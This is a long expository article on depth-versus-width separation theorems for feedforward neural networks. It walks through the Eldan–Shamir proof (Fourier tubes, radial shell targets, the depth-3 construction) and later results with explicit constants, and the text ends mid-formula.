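# Depth versus width in multilayer neural networks: the exponential separation theorems and what they assume

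## Depth, width and approximation error

A feedforward neural network computes a function by passing numbers through a sequence of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A layer's width is its number of neurons, and the network's depth is roughly its number of layers. Modern machine learning relies on deep networks, and one mathematical attempt to explain why is the depth separation, a proof that a small network of some depth computes a function that a shallower network can approximate only with far more neurons. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, proved the best-known theorem of this kind, in which a second hidden layer saves exponentially many neurons. Safran (2026), in *Every Layer Counts*, proved that every further layer can do the same.

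### Counting layers

Take an input $x$ made of $d$ real numbers, where $d$ is the input dimension. (A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has $d = 3072$.) A fully connected network with one hidden layer computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\sigma(\langle u_i, x\rangle + b_i).$$

Here $m$ is the width, $u_i$ is a list of $d$ weights, $\langle u_i, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the inputs, $v_i$ and $b_i$ are single numbers, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. With two hidden layers, the outputs of the first become the inputs of the second:

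$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_{ij}\,\sigma(\langle u_j, x\rangle + b_j) + c_i\Big).$$

The layers are fully connected, meaning that every neuron in the second layer takes input from every neuron in the first. The output layer computes a weighted sum without applying $\sigma$.

The depth of a network is the number of hidden layers plus one for the linear output layer, so the first formula has depth 2 and the second has depth 3. Conventions for counting layers vary. Eldan and Shamir call these networks "2-layer" and "3-layer", while Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, count only hidden layers, so their "1-layer" network has depth 2. If the hidden layers differ in size, the network's width is the size of the largest.

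Three activation functions come up often. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is $\max\{0, z\}$, which is zero for negative $z$ and $z$ otherwise. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The threshold function jumps from 0 to 1 when $z$ reaches zero. Some nonlinearity is necessary. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if every activation function is the identity, a network of any depth reduces to a single weighted sum plus a constant.

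A single threshold neuron cannot compute the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, because no straight line separates the points $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A hidden layer of two threshold neurons with a linear output can compute it as $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12) - \sigma(x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac32)$. More generally, Eldan and Shamir give a depth-2 network with about $d$ threshold neurons that computes the parity of $d$ bits, that is, whether the number of 1s is odd. Boolean circuits, which consist of logical gates, cannot compute parity at any constant depth with polynomially many gates. Hardness results for circuits therefore do not automatically carry over to neural networks.

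A threshold circuit is a network with binary inputs in which every unit, including the output, returns 0 or 1 depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Complexity theorists have long studied how much extra depth helps such circuits. According to Safran, they still cannot prove an exponential gap between depths 2 and 3 when the depth-2 circuit may use arbitrarily large weights.

### Ridges and ripples

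A single neuron $\sigma(\langle u, x\rangle + b)$ depends on $x$ only through $\langle u, x\rangle$, so its value doesn't change when $x$ moves perpendicular to $u$. A function that varies in only one direction is called a ridge function, and its graph over the plane looks like a sheet of corrugated iron. A depth-2 network is a sum of $m$ ridge functions, each with its own direction.

A radial function depends only on the distance of $x$ from the origin, like the ripples around a stone dropped in a pond. In the plane, a moderate number of waves, each varying along a single direction, can add up to a fair approximation of circular ripples if their directions are evenly spaced. In a hundred dimensions there are vastly more directions to cover, and Eldan and Shamir used this difficulty to prove their separation theorem.

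### Measuring the error

To say that a network $N$ approximates a target function $f$, one has to fix a measure of error. The strictest common choice is uniform error, the largest gap $|N(x) - f(x)|$ anywhere in some region. Depth separations mostly use the squared error under a distribution $D$, which averages the squared gap over inputs that come from $D$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[(N(x) - f(x))^2\big].$$

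The choice of $D$ matters because a network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong where $D$ puts almost no probability. A proof that a network must have large average error is stronger than a proof that it must go wrong at some point, but it holds only for the particular $D$ in the proof. If $f$ takes values between 0 and 1, the constant function $\tfrac12$ has squared error at most $\tfrac14$ under every distribution. A lower bound such as $\tfrac1{24}$ on a network's squared error therefore means that the network can remove at most five-sixths of the constant's error.

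The Lipschitz constant of $f$, the steepest rate at which $f$ can change, is the smallest $L$ for which $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ holds for all $x$ and $y$. How much $f$ can vary depends on both $L$ and the size of the region where the inputs lie. Stretching the inputs by a factor of 1000 divides $L$ by 1000 and enlarges the region by the same factor. Dividing a network's first-layer weights by 1000 adapts it to this change without altering its depth or width. Safran makes explicit that the exponential scale in a separation can move between the steepness of the target and the spread of the inputs, so checking only one of them can miss it.

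"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the required width grows with the input dimension $d$. Polynomial width is at most a fixed power of $d$, such as $d^4$, and exponential width is at least about $2^{cd}$ for some constant $c > 0$.

| Input dimension $d$ | $d^4$ | $2^d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| 50 | 6,250,000 | about $10^{15}$ |
| 100 | 100,000,000 | about $10^{30}$ |

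At $d = 100$, the first number is a large network and the second is one too large to build. At $d = 10$, the exponential is the smaller of the two. The constant $c$ also matters, since with $c = 1/100$, $2^{cd}$ is only 2 at $d = 100$. These theorems describe what happens as $d$ grows, and they need not imply a large gap at any particular $d$.

### The theorems of 1989

Three papers from 1989 showed that networks need only one hidden layer (depth 2) to approximate continuous functions to any accuracy. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that depth-2 networks with a continuous sigmoidal activation can approximate every continuous function on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ to within any $\varepsilon > 0$ at every point. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved a version that also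 covers discontinuous activations such as the threshold, and Ken-ichi Funahashi reached a similar result. Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved in 1993, as cited by Mukherjee and Talukdar, that a continuous activation function gives universal approximation with one hidden layer exactly when it is not a polynomial.

The one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose $f$ on $[0,1]$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. Divide the interval into $m = \lceil L/\varepsilon\rceil$ equal pieces and place one threshold neuron at the start of each. The first neuron contributes $f(0)$, and each later one adds the change in $f$ since the previous cut. The sum is a staircase that agrees with $f$ at every cut. Between cuts $f$ changes by at most $L/m \le \varepsilon$, so the staircase is never off by more than $\varepsilon$.

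In $d$ dimensions the same idea uses boxes instead of intervals, and a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ needs on the order of $(L/\varepsilon)^d$ of them. With $L/\varepsilon = 10$ and $d = 100$, that is $10^{100}$ boxes.

Each box also costs more with one hidden layer than with two. A point lies in a box when all $d$ of its coordinates lie in the right intervals. With two hidden layers this is cheap: $2d$ threshold neurons in the first layer test the edges of the intervals, and one neuron in the second fires only if every coordinate passes. With one hidden layer there is no second neuron to combine the tests. One way round this is to build the bump from cosines and use an identity that Zhao gives,

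$$\prod_{j=1}^{d}\cos(t_j) = 2^{-d}\sum_{\eta \in \{\pm1\}^d}\cos(\langle \eta, t\rangle),$$

which turns a product of $d$ cosines into a sum of ridge functions. The sum has $2^d$ terms. This is suggestive, but it proves nothing against shallow networks, because some cleverer construction might get by with fewer terms.

Cybenko proves by contradiction that depth-2 networks can approximate every continuous function on the cube arbitrarily well. If they could not, the Hahn–Banach theorem from functional analysis would give a nonzero signed measure (a distribution of positive and negative mass over the cube) against which every neuron integrates to zero. As the sigmoids get steeper, the neurons approach indicators of half-spaces, so the measure would have to assign zero to every half-space. Cybenko shows that the Fourier transform of such a measure vanishes, so the measure is zero, which is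 a contradiction. The proof doesn't construct a network or give a bound on the width.

Cybenko ends his paper on universal approximation by asking how many neurons are needed for a given accuracy and which properties of the target function determine that number. He suspects that most problems will require "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also leave to others the question of how the number of hidden units must grow with the input dimension.

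In 1993, Andrew Barron showed that shallow networks can avoid the exponential cost for functions whose Fourier transform has little weight at high frequencies. Let $B$ be the function's average frequency, weighted by the size of its Fourier transform. In the form that Mukherjee and Talukdar state, a depth-2 network with $m + 1$ sigmoidal neurons can reach squared error at most $4r^2B^2/m$ under every distribution on a ball of radius $r$. This bound depends on the dimension $d$ only through $B$ and $r$, which may grow with $d$. For a target with modest $B$, one hidden layer is enough, and extra depth can save few neurons.

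Universal approximation leaves open whether a reasonably small shallow network can approximate every function that a small deep network computes. The box count doesn't settle this, because it is only an upper bound on the size one construction needs. Finding a function that is hard to approximate at depth 2 isn't enough either, because it may also be hard at depth 3. For example, an arbitrary continuous function can vary independently in each of exponentially many boxes, so it needs a large network at either depth. A depth separation requires a function that a small deeper network can approximate, and a proof that no small shallower network can, whatever its weights. Eldan and Shamir proved such a separation between depths 2 and 3.

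### From a theorem to an explanation

The theorem often serves as support for a much larger claim, that deep networks work well because they are deep. Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. Small deeper networks compute certain functions.
2. Shallower networks need exponential width to approximate those functions.
3. The functions that matter in practice are like these.
4. Training finds the deep solution.
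5. So depth explains why deep networks succeed.

Eldan and Shamir prove only steps 1 and 2, for a particular function and input distribution in each sufficiently large dimension.

Step 3 usually rests on an intuition about hierarchy. Mukherjee and Talukdar argue that tasks in vision, language and speech have a layered structure, which deep networks mirror, while a shallow network needs many more units because it has to flatten that structure. This is plausible, but nobody has a formula for the function that takes a photograph to its correct label, let alone a proof that this function is hard for shallow networks to approximate. A function can have a layered description and still be easy to approximate with a single layer, and Barron's theorem shows that high dimension alone does not make a function hard to approximate.

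Step 4 concerns training, which the first two steps leave out. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) bounds the excess error of a trained network by three terms. Approximation error is the error that even the best network of the given shape would leave. Optimisation error arises when training fails to find the weights that best fit the data, and generalisation error arises because the data are only a sample. The lower bound in step 2 limits how small the approximation error of a narrow shallow network can be, so no training method or amount of data can get below it. Step 1 shows only that a small deep network exists, and training might never find it. For this reason, *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) proves a different kind of result, that a stated training procedure learns the target with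 the deeper network.

Even if steps 3 and 4 were established, the conclusion would still depend on why shallow networks do worse in practice, when they do. In 1989, Hornik and colleagues listed the possible causes of a network's failure: inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or no deterministic relation between input and target. A shallow network that does badly on a real task may have too few neurons, or training may have missed good weights that exist at its present width. A lower bound on width is relevant only to a shortage of neurons.

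## The Eldan–Shamir theorem and its proof

Eldan and Shamir presented their theorem at the 2016 Conference on Learning Theory. It shows that a small three-layer network can express functions on R^d that no two-layer network can approximate beyond a constant accuracy unless its width is exponential in d. The proof uses the Fourier transform to turn the approximation error into a question about how much of a high-dimensional sphere can be covered by tubes, one for each neuron in the two-layer network. Most of the proof constructs a target function whose Fourier transform has enough mass far from the origin, where each tube covers a tiny fraction of the sphere.

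### The statement

Two positive constants, $c$ and $C$, serve for every dimension. For each $d > C$ there exist a probability distribution $\mu$ on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and a target function $g$ with these properties:

1. The values of $g$ lie between $-2$ and $2$, $g(x) = 0$ whenever $\|x\| > C\sqrt d$, and a depth-3 network of width at most $C c_\sigma d^{19/4}$ computes $g$.
2. Every depth-2 network $N$ of width at most $c\,e^{cd}$ has squared error

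$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[(N(x) - g(x))^2\big] \ge c.$$

The theorem assumes that the activation function $\sigma$ has a constant $c_\sigma$ such that $c_\sigma aL/\delta$ neurons are enough to approximate, to within $\delta$, any function of one variable that has Lipschitz constant $L$ and is constant outside $[-a, a]$. For the ReLU, $c_\sigma = 3$ works. The only other assumption on the activation is that it grows no faster than some power of its input.

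The distribution and the target come first, and the depth-2 network may depend on both, with weights of any size.

The radius $C\sqrt d$, beyond which the target is zero, is an ordinary distance from the origin, since a vector whose $d$ coordinates all have size about 1 has length about $\sqrt d$. The width $d^{19/4}$ is small only in the sense of being polynomial in $d$. At $d = 100$ it is about 3.2 billion, before multiplying by the factor $C c_\sigma$.

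### From average error to frequencies

The Fourier transform writes a function as a superposition of waves. In $d$ dimensions each wave has a frequency vector $w$, whose direction is the direction in which the wave varies and whose length is the number of cycles per unit of distance. The transform of a function $h$ is

$$\hat h(w) = \int_{\mathbb{R}^d} h(x)\, e^{-2\pi i\langle x, w\rangle}\,dx,$$

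and it records how much of each wave $h$ contains. Plancherel's theorem states that the transform preserves total squared size, $\int |h|^2 = \int |\hat h|^2$. That total is the mass of $h$ in what follows.

Write the density of $\mu$ as $\varphi^2$, the square of some function $\varphi$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[(N-g)^2\big] = \int (N\varphi - g\varphi)^2\,dx = \int \big|\widehat{N\varphi}(w) - \widehat{g\varphi}(w)\big|^2\,dw.$$

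This works for any density, since every density has a square root. It turns the network's squared error into a squared distance between two Fourier transforms. The network therefore fails if $\widehat{N\varphi}$ is zero on a region where $\widehat{g\varphi}$ has a lot of mass.

Eldan and Shamir take $\varphi$ to be the Fourier transform of the indicator function of $B$, the ball of volume 1 centred at the origin. By Plancherel's theorem, $\int \varphi^2$ equals the volume of $B$, which is 1, so $\varphi^2$ is a probability density.

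In one dimension $B$ is the interval $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ and $\varphi(x) = \sin(\pi x)/(\pi x)$. In $d$ dimensions

$$\varphi(x) = \Big(\frac{R}{\|x\|}\Big)^{d/2} J_{d/2}\big(2\pi R\|x\|\big),$$

where $R$ is the radius of $B$ and $J_{d/2}$ is a Bessel function, an oscillating function whose waves slowly die away. The radius always lies between $\tfrac15\sqrt d$ and $\tfrac12\sqrt d$; at $d = 100$, a ball of volume 1 has a radius of about 2.5. The resulting distribution looks the same in every direction, has rings of high and low density, and has a heavy tail. It is a strange distribution to draw data from, and the reason for choosing it is what $\varphi$ does to the Fourier transform of a network.

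### One tube per neuron

The simplest ridge function is a single wave $\cos(2\pi\langle u, x\rangle)$. Its Fourier transform consists of two spikes, at $u$ and $-u$, which both lie on the line through the origin in the direction $u$. Any other ridge function in the direction $u$ is a superposition of waves that vary only along $u$, so its whole transform lies on the same line. A depth-2 network of width $m$ is a sum of $m$ ridge functions, so its transform lies on at most $m$ lines through the origin.

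A ReLU neuron grows without limit and has no Fourier transform in the ordinary sense. Eldan and Shamir therefore use tempered distributions, generalised functions for which the transform is still defined as long as growth is at most polynomial. This is where they use the growth assumption on $\sigma$. If $N\varphi$ has infinite mass, the network's squared error is also infinite, so the lower bound holds trivially.

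Multiplying by $\varphi$ then thickens the lines. The transform of a product is the convolution of the two transforms, and convolving with the indicator of $B$ smears every point into a copy of the ball $B$. Smearing all the points of a line in this way gives a tube of radius $R$, infinitely long, with the line as its axis. So

$$\widehat{N\varphi}(w) = 0 \quad\text{for every } w \text{ outside } T,$$

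where $T$ is a union of at most $m$ tubes through the origin.

This explains the unusual choice of $\varphi$. Other densities would also smear the lines, but the transform of a Gaussian, for instance, is another Gaussian, which is never zero. The transform of $\varphi$ is the indicator of a ball of radius $R$, so it smears each line into a tube of radius $R$, and $\widehat{N\varphi}$ is exactly zero outside these tubes.

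The argument uses only the direction of each neuron's weight vector. Multiplying the weights by a million moves the neuron's frequencies outward along the same line, and changing the activation function redistributes mass inside the same tube. Neurons that share a direction share a tube, so a network with a million neurons pointing in only ten directions has ten tubes. The theorem is in effect a lower bound on the number of directions, and Eldan and Shamir state the key proposition that way, for any sum of ridge functions that grow at most polynomially.

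### How little of a sphere a tube covers

On the sphere of radius $2R$ around the origin in frequency space, a point at angle $\theta$ from a tube's axis is at distance $2R\sin\theta$ from that axis. The point lies inside the tube when this distance is at most $R$, which means $\sin\theta \le \tfrac12$, or $\theta \le 30°$. The tube crosses the sphere at both ends, so it covers two opposite caps, each reaching $30°$ from the axis.

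In the plane these caps are large. Each is an arc of 60 degrees, so one tube covers a third of the circle and three tubes cover all of it. In three dimensions one tube covers about 13% of the sphere. In dimension $d$ the share is

$$p_d = \frac{\int_{\sqrt3/2}^{1} (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dt}{\int_{0}^{1} (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dt},$$

where $t$ is the cosine of the angle from the axis and the factor $(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$ measures how much of the sphere has that cosine. For large $d$ this factor is tiny except near $t = 0$. Almost every point of a high-dimensional sphere is nearly perpendicular to any axis fixed in advance: at $d = 100$ a typical cosine is about 0.1, and the tube requires at least 0.87.

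The integrals are easy to evaluate, and for large $d$ the share comes to about $1.84 \cdot 2^{-d}/\sqrt d$.

| Dimension $d$ | Share of the sphere in one tube | Tubes needed to cover it, at the very least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 8 |
| 10 | $5.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | about 1,800 |
| 20 | $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$ | about 2.6 million |
| 50 | $2.3 \times 10^{-16}$ | about $4 \times 10^{15}$ |
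| 100 | $1.5 \times 10^{-31}$ | about $7 \times 10^{30}$ |

The tubes cover an even smaller share of larger spheres, because their radius stays at $R$. At distance $10R$ from the origin, a tube reaches less than 6 degrees from its axis. So $m$ tubes together cover at most a share $m\,p_d$ of any sphere of radius $2R$ or more. Eldan and Shamir need only the cruder bound $m\,e^{-cd}$ and don't work out a value for this $c$.

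### A target with high frequencies in every direction

The network's transform is supported in the tubes, so the target's transform should have its mass outside them. The directions of the tubes can depend on the target, so the natural choice is to spread this mass evenly over all directions. If $g$ is radial, then so are $g\varphi$ and its transform. At any given distance from the origin, the fraction of the transform's mass inside the tubes is then at most the fraction of the sphere they cover.

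The remaining step is to find a radial $g$ for which a constant fraction of the mass of $\widehat{g\varphi}$ lies more than $2R$ from the origin. Eldan and Shamir build this function using thin spherical shells, and they call its construction the technical bulk of the proof.

Take the indicator of a shell with inner radius $\ell$ and thickness $\delta$. Its mass is its volume, which is proportional to $\delta$. Its transform at any frequency is at most its volume, so the squared transform is of order $\delta^2$, and so is the mass inside any fixed ball of frequencies. The fraction of the mass at low frequencies is therefore of order $\delta^2/\delta = \delta$, and thinning the shell pushes its mass outward. The precise bound is that at most a fraction

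$$2\pi^2\, d\,\ell\,\delta\,\Big(1+\frac{\delta}{\ell}\Big)^d$$

lies within distance $2R$ of the origin. With $\delta \le 1/(50\,d\,\ell)$ this is below one half, so at least half the mass lies beyond $2R$.

That condition fixes how many shells the construction needs. Eldan and Shamir place their shells between the radii $\alpha\sqrt d$ and $2\alpha\sqrt d$, where $\alpha$ is a large constant. There $\ell$ is of order $\sqrt d$, so $\delta$ must be of order $d^{-3/2}$, and dividing a range of length $\alpha\sqrt d$ into pieces of that thickness takes a number $n$ of shells of order $d^2$. (At this step the paper's proof takes the thickness to be $1/n$, where its own definition of the shells gives $\alpha\sqrt d/n$. A larger constant in $n$ repairs the slip.)

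But high frequencies in $g$ are not enough, because the error formula involves $g\varphi$. Multiplying by $\varphi$ averages the transform of $g$ over balls of radius $R$, which can smooth out oscillations. In their survey, Berner and colleagues identify this as the reason the construction is so delicate.

Across a sufficiently thin shell, $\varphi$ is nearly constant. Its largest and smallest values differ by a factor of at most $1 + d^{-1/2}$, so multiplying the shell's indicator by $\varphi$ is nearly the same as multiplying it by a number. This fails near the zeros of $\varphi$, where the ratio between two nearby values can be arbitrarily large. Eldan and Shamir therefore discard every shell that contains a radius $r$ at which $J_{d/2}^2(2\pi R r)$ is below $1/(80\pi R r)$, and they set the target to zero on those shells. The remaining shells together have probability at least $0.003/\alpha$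 under $\mu$. For each of them, at least a quarter of the mass of $g_i\varphi$, where $g_i$ is the indicator of the $i$-th shell, lies beyond distance $2R$.

One thin shell cannot serve as the target alone, because it holds only about a $1/d^2$ share of an already modest probability, and a network that outputs zero everywhere would have almost no error. The target has to combine the shells, but simply adding them up fails because neighbouring shells cancel each other's high frequencies. The sum would be 1 on one thick shell, and its product with $\varphi$ would be $\varphi$ cut off at two radii. The transform of $\varphi$ is the indicator of $B$, which has no mass beyond $R$, so only the two cut edges would produce high frequencies.

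Eldan and Shamir prevent the cancellation by giving each shell a sign $\varepsilon_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$:

$$\tilde g(x) = \sum_{i} \varepsilon_i\, g_i(x).$$

Suppose coin flips decide the signs, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of a function with frequencies beyond $2R$. Then the average mass beyond $2R$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_i \varepsilon_i P(g_i\varphi)\Big\|^2 = \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j]\,\langle P(g_i\varphi), P(g_j\varphi)\rangle = \sum_i \|P(g_i\varphi)\|^2.$$

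The cross terms average to zero because for two different shells the product $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ is as often $+1$ as $-1$. Each remaining term is at least a quarter of the mass of its shell. Since the shells don't overlap, the total mass of $\tilde g\varphi$ is the same for every choice of signs, and on average at least a quarter of it lies beyond $2R$. Some choice of signs therefore puts at least a quarter of the mass beyond $2R$, and that choice gives the target.

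### Closing the lower bound

Everything is now in place. Take any depth-2 network $N$ of width $m$. Its transform $\widehat{N\varphi}$ is zero outside the tubes, so whatever mass $\widehat{\tilde g\varphi}$ has outside the tubes counts in full towards the error. At least a quarter of the target's mass lies beyond $2R$, it is spread evenly over directions, and the tubes capture at most a share $m\,p_d$ of it. Hence

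$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big[(N-\tilde g)^2\big] \;\ge\; (1 - m\,p_d)\cdot\frac14\cdot\frac{0.003}{\alpha}.$$

If $m \le 1/(2p_d)$, the squared error is at least $0.000375/\alpha$. At $d = 100$, this bound holds for networks with up to about $3 \times 10^{30}$ neurons, provided that dimension is large enough for the other steps.

Eldan and Shamir instead rescale $\widehat{N\varphi}$ and $\widehat{\tilde g\varphi}$ to unit mass and show that their inner product is below 1 by at least a constant, so the two can't be close. In *Depth separation beyond radial functions*, Venturi, Jelassi and colleagues (2021) use the shorter argument, subtracting the mass in the tubes, for a different target. Both arguments rely on the fact that a depth-2 network's transform stays in the tubes and the target's doesn't.

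The argument needs high dimension, which enters through $p_d$. In the plane, the tubes of a network with three well-chosen directions cover the whole circle of radius $2R$, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. In any dimension, the bound becomes trivial once $m$ reaches $1/p_d$. It must become trivial at some width because, by universal approximation, a wide enough network can approximate the function.

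### The depth-3 network

A depth-2 network can compute one radial function cheaply. The squared length $\|x\|^2 = x_1^2 + \dots + x_d^2$ is a sum of $d$ ridge functions, one for each coordinate, and a modest number of neurons can approximate each square. What a depth-2 network lacks is a way to do anything further with the result. A second hidden layer supplies it, and that is the whole idea of the construction:

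1. For each coordinate $x_j$, a group of neurons in the first hidden layer approximates the one-variable function $\min\{x_j^2, a^2\}$, where $a$ is the radius beyond which the target is zero.
2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all these outputs, and so receives an approximation of $\|x\|^2$ as its input.
3. The second hidden layer and the output together approximate the one-variable function that takes $s$ to $f(\sqrt s)$, where $f(r)$ is the value of the target at distance $r$ from the origin.

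Capping the squares at $a^2$ keeps each one-variable function constant outside a bounded interval, as the assumption on the activation function requires. The cap does no harm where $\|x\| > a$, because the target is zero there and the sum of the capped squares is still at least $a^2$.

The shell function $\tilde g$ jumps at the edge of every shell, so a network with a continuous activation cannot compute it exactly. Eldan and Shamir replace the jumps with ramps, which gives a function with Lipschitz constant $n$, the number of shells. The ramps occupy so little probability that the squared difference from $\tilde g$ under $\mu$ is at most $3/(\alpha^2\sqrt d)$. They then apply the construction to the ramped function, and the resulting network's output is the $g$ of the theorem. It is only approximately radial, because the network computes squares only approximately. Since $g$ is close to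 $\tilde g$ and every narrow depth-2 network is far from $\tilde g$, every such network is also far from $g$, though with a smaller constant.

The curious exponent $19/4$ comes from bookkeeping. For a radial function with Lipschitz constant $L$ that is nonzero only at distances between $r$ and $a$ from the origin, the construction reaches accuracy $\delta$ at every point with width

$$\frac{2c_\sigma d^2 a^2 L}{\sqrt r\,\delta} + 1.$$

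One factor of $d$ counts the coordinates. The other arises because the errors of $d$ approximate squares add up, so each square needs accuracy of order $1/d$. For the shell target, $a^2$ is of order $d$, $L$ is of order $d^2$ and $\sqrt r$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, which gives $d^2 \cdot d \cdot d^2 / d^{1/4} = d^{19/4}$. Eldan and Shamir do not try to find the narrowest network, and any polynomial width is enough for their purpose.

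The same depth-3 construction works for every radial function whose radius and Lipschitz constant are polynomial in $d$. Eldan and Shamir conjecture that many more of these functions are hard at depth 2, but they prove hardness only for the shell target.

### The missing constants

The theorem gives no numerical values for $c$ and $C$, and it uses each for three quantities. $C$ is the smallest dimension covered, a factor in the radius of the target and a factor in the width of the depth-3 network. $c$ is a factor in the width bound for depth-2 networks, the rate in that bound's exponent and the error. Reusing letters this way is normal in a theorem about growth rates and keeps the statement short, but it makes the statement look weaker than what the proof shows.

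A network that outputs zero everywhere has a squared error on the shell target equal to the probability that an input lands in one of the shells. The paper's bounds on Bessel functions put this probability at no more than $0.65/\alpha$. The error constant $c$ can't be larger than roughly that, and the same $c$ appears in the exponent of the width bound $c\,e^{cd}$. If $\alpha$ were 100, $c$ would be at most about 0.0065, and the bound would stay below one neuron until $d$ was around 775. For a larger $\alpha$, this threshold would be higher.

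The geometry gives a much faster exponential than the theorem states. In the inequality that closes the lower bound, the error is of order $1/\alpha$ and the permitted width grows like $2^d\sqrt d$, whatever $\alpha$ is, so the slow exponential is an artefact of the statement. The requirement that $d$ exceed $C$ is harder to remove. The step that leaves each shell a quarter of its mass beyond $2R$ alone needs $d \ge 64$ as the paper writes it, because it uses $1 - 4/\sqrt d \ge \tfrac12$. The table's entry for $d = 10$ is correct geometry, but the theorem doesn't cover that dimension. The paper also doesn't establish how large $\alpha$ has to be, and the error guarantee shrinks in proportion as $\alpha$ grows.

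Later theorems give explicit constants. In separating depth 3 from depth 2, Safran shows that depth-2 ReLU networks of width up to $2^d/(2d)$ have squared error at least $\tfrac1{24}$. At $d = 100$, this covers widths up to about $6 \times 10^{27}$. The proof uses a different target and a distribution that puts all its mass exponentially far from the origin.

Venturi and colleagues stay much closer to the tube argument and track the constants through it. Their example is the complex-valued function

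$$f(x) = \exp\Big(2\pi i\, d^2 \sum_{k=1}^{d}\max\{0, x_k\}\Big),$$

with inputs whose coordinates are independent, each with density $\tfrac32\big(\sin(\pi x_k)/(\pi x_k)\big)^4$. They show that every depth-2 network with $m$ neurons has squared error at least

$$1 - 1300\,m\,d^2\,(0.75)^d,$$

while a depth-3 network of polynomial width can approximate $f$ to any fixed accuracy. Since $|f| = 1$ everywhere, the zero network has squared error exactly 1, which makes the scale easy to read. At $d = 100$, a depth-2 network needs about 180,000 neurons before the bound lets its squared error fall below $\tfrac14$. At $d = 200$ it needs about $10^{17}$. Below $d = 53$ the bound is negative even for a single neuron and gives no information.

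The function works for much the same reason as the shells. The signs of the $d$ coordinates divide space into $2^d$ regions. Within each region the sum runs over only the positive coordinates, so $f$ is a pure wave there, with a different frequency vector for each region. The vector's entries are $d^2$ for the positive coordinates and 0 for the others. The Fourier mass of $f$ is therefore spread over exponentially many directions, far from the origin, and a tube can contain only a tiny part of it. The function isn't radial, and a single layer of $d$ ReLU neurons spreads the mass as radial symmetry did for the shells.

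### The missing signs

Venturi and colleagues also give an explicit formula for their target. Eldan and Shamir's shell target depends on a choice of signs, and their averaging argument proves that a good choice exists without identifying one. This is no defect in an existence theorem, but it means that nobody can pick a dimension and plot the function from the paper.

The bound on the average also implies that at least a seventh of all sign patterns leave at least an eighth of the mass beyond $2R$, and each of these is hard for depth-2 networks, with half the error constant. The fraction of the mass beyond $2R$ is always between 0 and 1, and its average over all sign patterns is at least $\tfrac14$. If fewer than a seventh of the patterns had a fraction of at least $\tfrac18$, the average would be below $\tfrac14$. One can therefore find a concrete hard function by choosing signs at random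 and testing the result. Because everything is radial, each test only requires integrals in one variable, and a few attempts should be enough.

Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, used a reduction to remove the signs. The indicator of a shell between the radii $a_i$ and $b_i$ is the indicator of the ball of radius $b_i$ minus that of the ball of radius $a_i$, so the shell target is a signed sum of about $d^2$ ball indicators. Suppose narrow depth-2 networks could approximate the indicator of the unit ball with squared error $\epsilon$ under every distribution. Rescaling the inputs would then give equally good approximations of every ball indicator in the sum under $\mu$. Adding those networks with the right signs would give one depth-2 network for $\tilde g$. Its width would be larger only by a factor of order $d^2$,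 and the square root of its error would be at most $2n\sqrt\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of shells.

Eldan and Shamir's theorem rules that out if $2n\sqrt\epsilon$ is a small enough constant, so $\epsilon$ must be at least of order $1/n^2$, or $1/d^4$. Even a function as simple as the indicator of a ball therefore needs exponential width at depth 2 to get squared error below a constant times $1/d^4$. With two hidden layers, width of order $d^2/\epsilon$ is enough for squared error $\epsilon$, by the same method of summing squares and then applying a function of one variable.

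The explicit target comes with a weaker bound. At $d = 100$, $1/d^4$ is $10^{-8}$, so the bound doesn't rule out a small depth-2 network that approximates the ball with a squared error of, say, one in a million. Part of the construction is also still unspecified, but it is now the distribution's scale instead of the target. The argument shows that at least one of the roughly $d^2$ balls is hard under $\mu$ but doesn't identify which, so for the unit ball the hard distribution is a rescaled copy of $\mu$ whose scale is unknown.

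## Which activation functions the theorem covers

The tube argument works for almost any activation function, but some activation functions can't be used to build the depth-3 network. Eldan and Shamir therefore place two conditions on the activation function $\sigma$, one for the lower bound and one for the construction.

### The growth condition and the approximation condition

The growth condition, their Assumption 2, requires $\sigma$ to be measurable (a technical property that makes the integrals meaningful) and to satisfy, for some constants $C_0, \kappa > 0$ and every real $z$,

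$$|\sigma(z)| \le C_0\,(1 + |z|^{\kappa}).$$

The approximation condition, their Assumption 1, concerns functions of one variable. Take any $f$ that has Lipschitz constant $L$ and is constant outside an interval $[-a, a]$, and any $\delta > 0$. Some sum of neurons

$$h(z) = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{w} \alpha_i\,\sigma(\beta_i z - \gamma_i), \qquad w \le c_\sigma \frac{aL}{\delta},$$

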